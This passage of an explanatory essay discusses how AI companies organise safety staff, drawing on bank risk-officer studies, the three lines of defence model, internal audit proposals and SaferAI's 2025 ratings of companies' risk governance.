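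Having someone with the title of chief risk officer was not enough. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so in the crisis they differed in how much power the officer had and how attentive the board was. Neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight explained the full result on its own.

Other researchers are less optimistic about such officers. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and then bought far more of the new, complicated derivatives that worried regulators. The researchers suggested that the officers wanted the highest return for each unit of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Kim Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk "up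 to the edge of allowable limits", and that other managers may have become less careful because somebody else was now in charge of risk.

The two studies are compatible, since one measures how much power risk managers had and the other measures what happened after banks appointed them. Together they suggest that independence helps only if the risk manager's job is to reduce risk. An AI company could have the same problem whether its safety staff work in a separate team or are spread across other teams. A safety expert whose manager praises her for getting products approved may become very good at bringing them just under the company's danger threshold.

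The bank study also doesn't compare central teams with embedded staff. A bank with a powerful chief risk officer could also have risk specialists on every trading floor. The study supports having someone senior and independent at the centre, but provides little evidence about where everyone else should work. Its measure of harm is also poorly suited to AI companies. A bank's losses show up in its share price within days, but if a chatbot helps a criminal or treats one group of people unfairly, the people harmed are usually not shareholders, and the company's share price may not move.

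### The three lines model

Many industries have both central and embedded staff, usually in an arrangement called the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use it.

The first line is the people who make the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI company, these would be research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products. The second line is risk managers and compliance staff, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Directors are mostly part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they need somebody inside the company who doesn't work for those executives.

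In the "three lines of defence" model of risk management, safety staff embedded in product teams belong to the first line, which manages the risks of its own work. The second line oversees and challenges the first. A company that breaks up a central safety team and moves its members into product groups may strengthen the first line but leave nobody in the second. It would then have as many safety staff as before, but none whose job is to challenge the product manager.

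However, Schuett preferred expanding a large company's existing risk department, under a chief risk officer, to using a central AI safety or ethics team as the second line of defence. Schuett argued that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, and that giving them the task could blur who is accountable. This view gives some support to Google's decision in 2024 to move its principles reviewers into an established department, provided the department took on the harms those reviewers used to look for. Schuett warned that existing risk departments were mostly concerned with lawsuits and reputation.

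In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisations followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence was about internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. Critics say that the second line sees only what the first line chooses to show it, and that three sets of people may each rely on the others to catch a problem. Banks used versions of the model before the financial crisis, but it did not prevent the crisis.

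In the Swahili test example, the second line would take the result to someone who could delay the launch. Internal auditors would probably arrive months later and could ask why the team had marked a dangerous fault "fix after launch", who had agreed, and how many similar cases there were. That wouldn't stop the first launch, but a product manager who expects such questions may decide differently.

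Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, proposed that auditors examine the model's behaviour, the security and monitoring around it, and how the company makes decisions. Checks on a model's behaviour are expensive and soon go out of date. Checks on decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer. They would also be useful after a team is dissolved, since an auditor could establish whether anyone still had the team's authority.

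Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies covered this, because most concerned particular models or computer security. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to start. They must make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or a similar body, though they can choose who does the checking. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) also applies the three lines to AI companies, and suggests that the board's audit committee examine whether the arrangement works in practice.

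### What outsiders can measure

The number of safety staff is the most obvious measure for outsiders to use, but it is a poor guide to whether a company can still find and stop dangerous products after embedding those staff in other teams. Suppose a company has 30 central reviewers and moves 27 of them to product teams, where each spends half the week on ordinary product work. It can still report 30 safety specialists, although it now has the equivalent of 16.5 working full-time on safety.

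Published research can show whether alignment work continues, but not whether anyone is checking products. Papers also appear some time after the research is done, so anyone who simply counted them would credit the new structure with papers that the Superalignment team had nearly finished before it was replaced.

Compute would be the best measure for long-term research, because researchers can't run large experiments without it. But companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for safety, and they can define that category broadly. OpenAI, for example, uses compute to monitor its agents, which is real safety work but not research into future systems.

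Outside ratings compare companies on the same questions. In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave these scores:

| Company | Risk governance score |
|---|---|
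| Anthropic | 49% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Median of all 12 companies | 20% |

Most of the frameworks did not provide for the second and third lines. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and Anthropic was the only company to describe such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. A company that combined the best existing provisions from all 12 would have scored 75%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying what others already had.

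These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score well while ignoring its own rules, or badly despite having excellent private procedures. xAI scored slightly higher than Meta, despite later doubts about whether xAI had a real safety team. OpenAI ranked second overall among the 12 companies after it had closed both its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Raters also disagree. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%, because it also considered things such as published safety research. Meta and Anthropic have since replaced the documents that SaferAI scored.

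None of these measures can isolate the effect of closing a team, because too much else changes. Microsoft's full-time responsible AI staff grew after it closed its ethics and society team, but its AI business was also expanding rapidly. Nobody knows how many responsible AI staff it would have employed if it had kept the team. Comparing Microsoft with a company that kept a similar team would help only if the two had similar products, leaders and legal duties. Serious accidents are also rare, so several quiet years would prove little about either structure.

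A record of what happens to warnings would be more useful. For every test result that called for a delay, a company could record when staff found the problem, who received the report, who made the decision and what they did. If managers overruled two warnings in ten before a team was split up and six in ten afterwards, that would be strong evidence of a change. The number of warnings alone would be ambiguous, since it could fall because embedded staff were fixing problems early or because they had learned not to write them down.

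### When embedding could work

The evidence from NASA and the banks suggests several conditions under which a company could embed most of its safety staff without losing what a central team did:

- **Independent pay.** Someone outside the product team sets the specialists' pay, promotion and budget. NASA failed on this point even though it had a central office.
- **A way round the manager.** Specialists can send a serious result directly to a senior safety executive as part of their normal duties, and that executive can take it to whoever approves the launch.
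- **A written decision.** Anyone who overrules a warning signs the decision and gives a reason. OpenAI's framework already requires written reports, but does not require it to publish who disagreed.
- **One picture of the risks.** A small group collects results from every product and looks for shared causes.
- **Early access.** Specialists see plans and unfinished models, so that a company gets the main benefit it claims for embedding.
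- **Protected research.** Long-term work has its own money and compute, in amounts precise enough for researchers to tell whether they have received them.
- **An outside check.** Internal auditors or independent assessors test whether the other conditions hold, and report to the board.

Early access is the only one of these conditions that a company can meet by embedding safety staff in product teams. The others require at least a few people who don't work for any product team and a budget that product managers can't cut, so a company that moves all its safety staff into product teams can't meet them.
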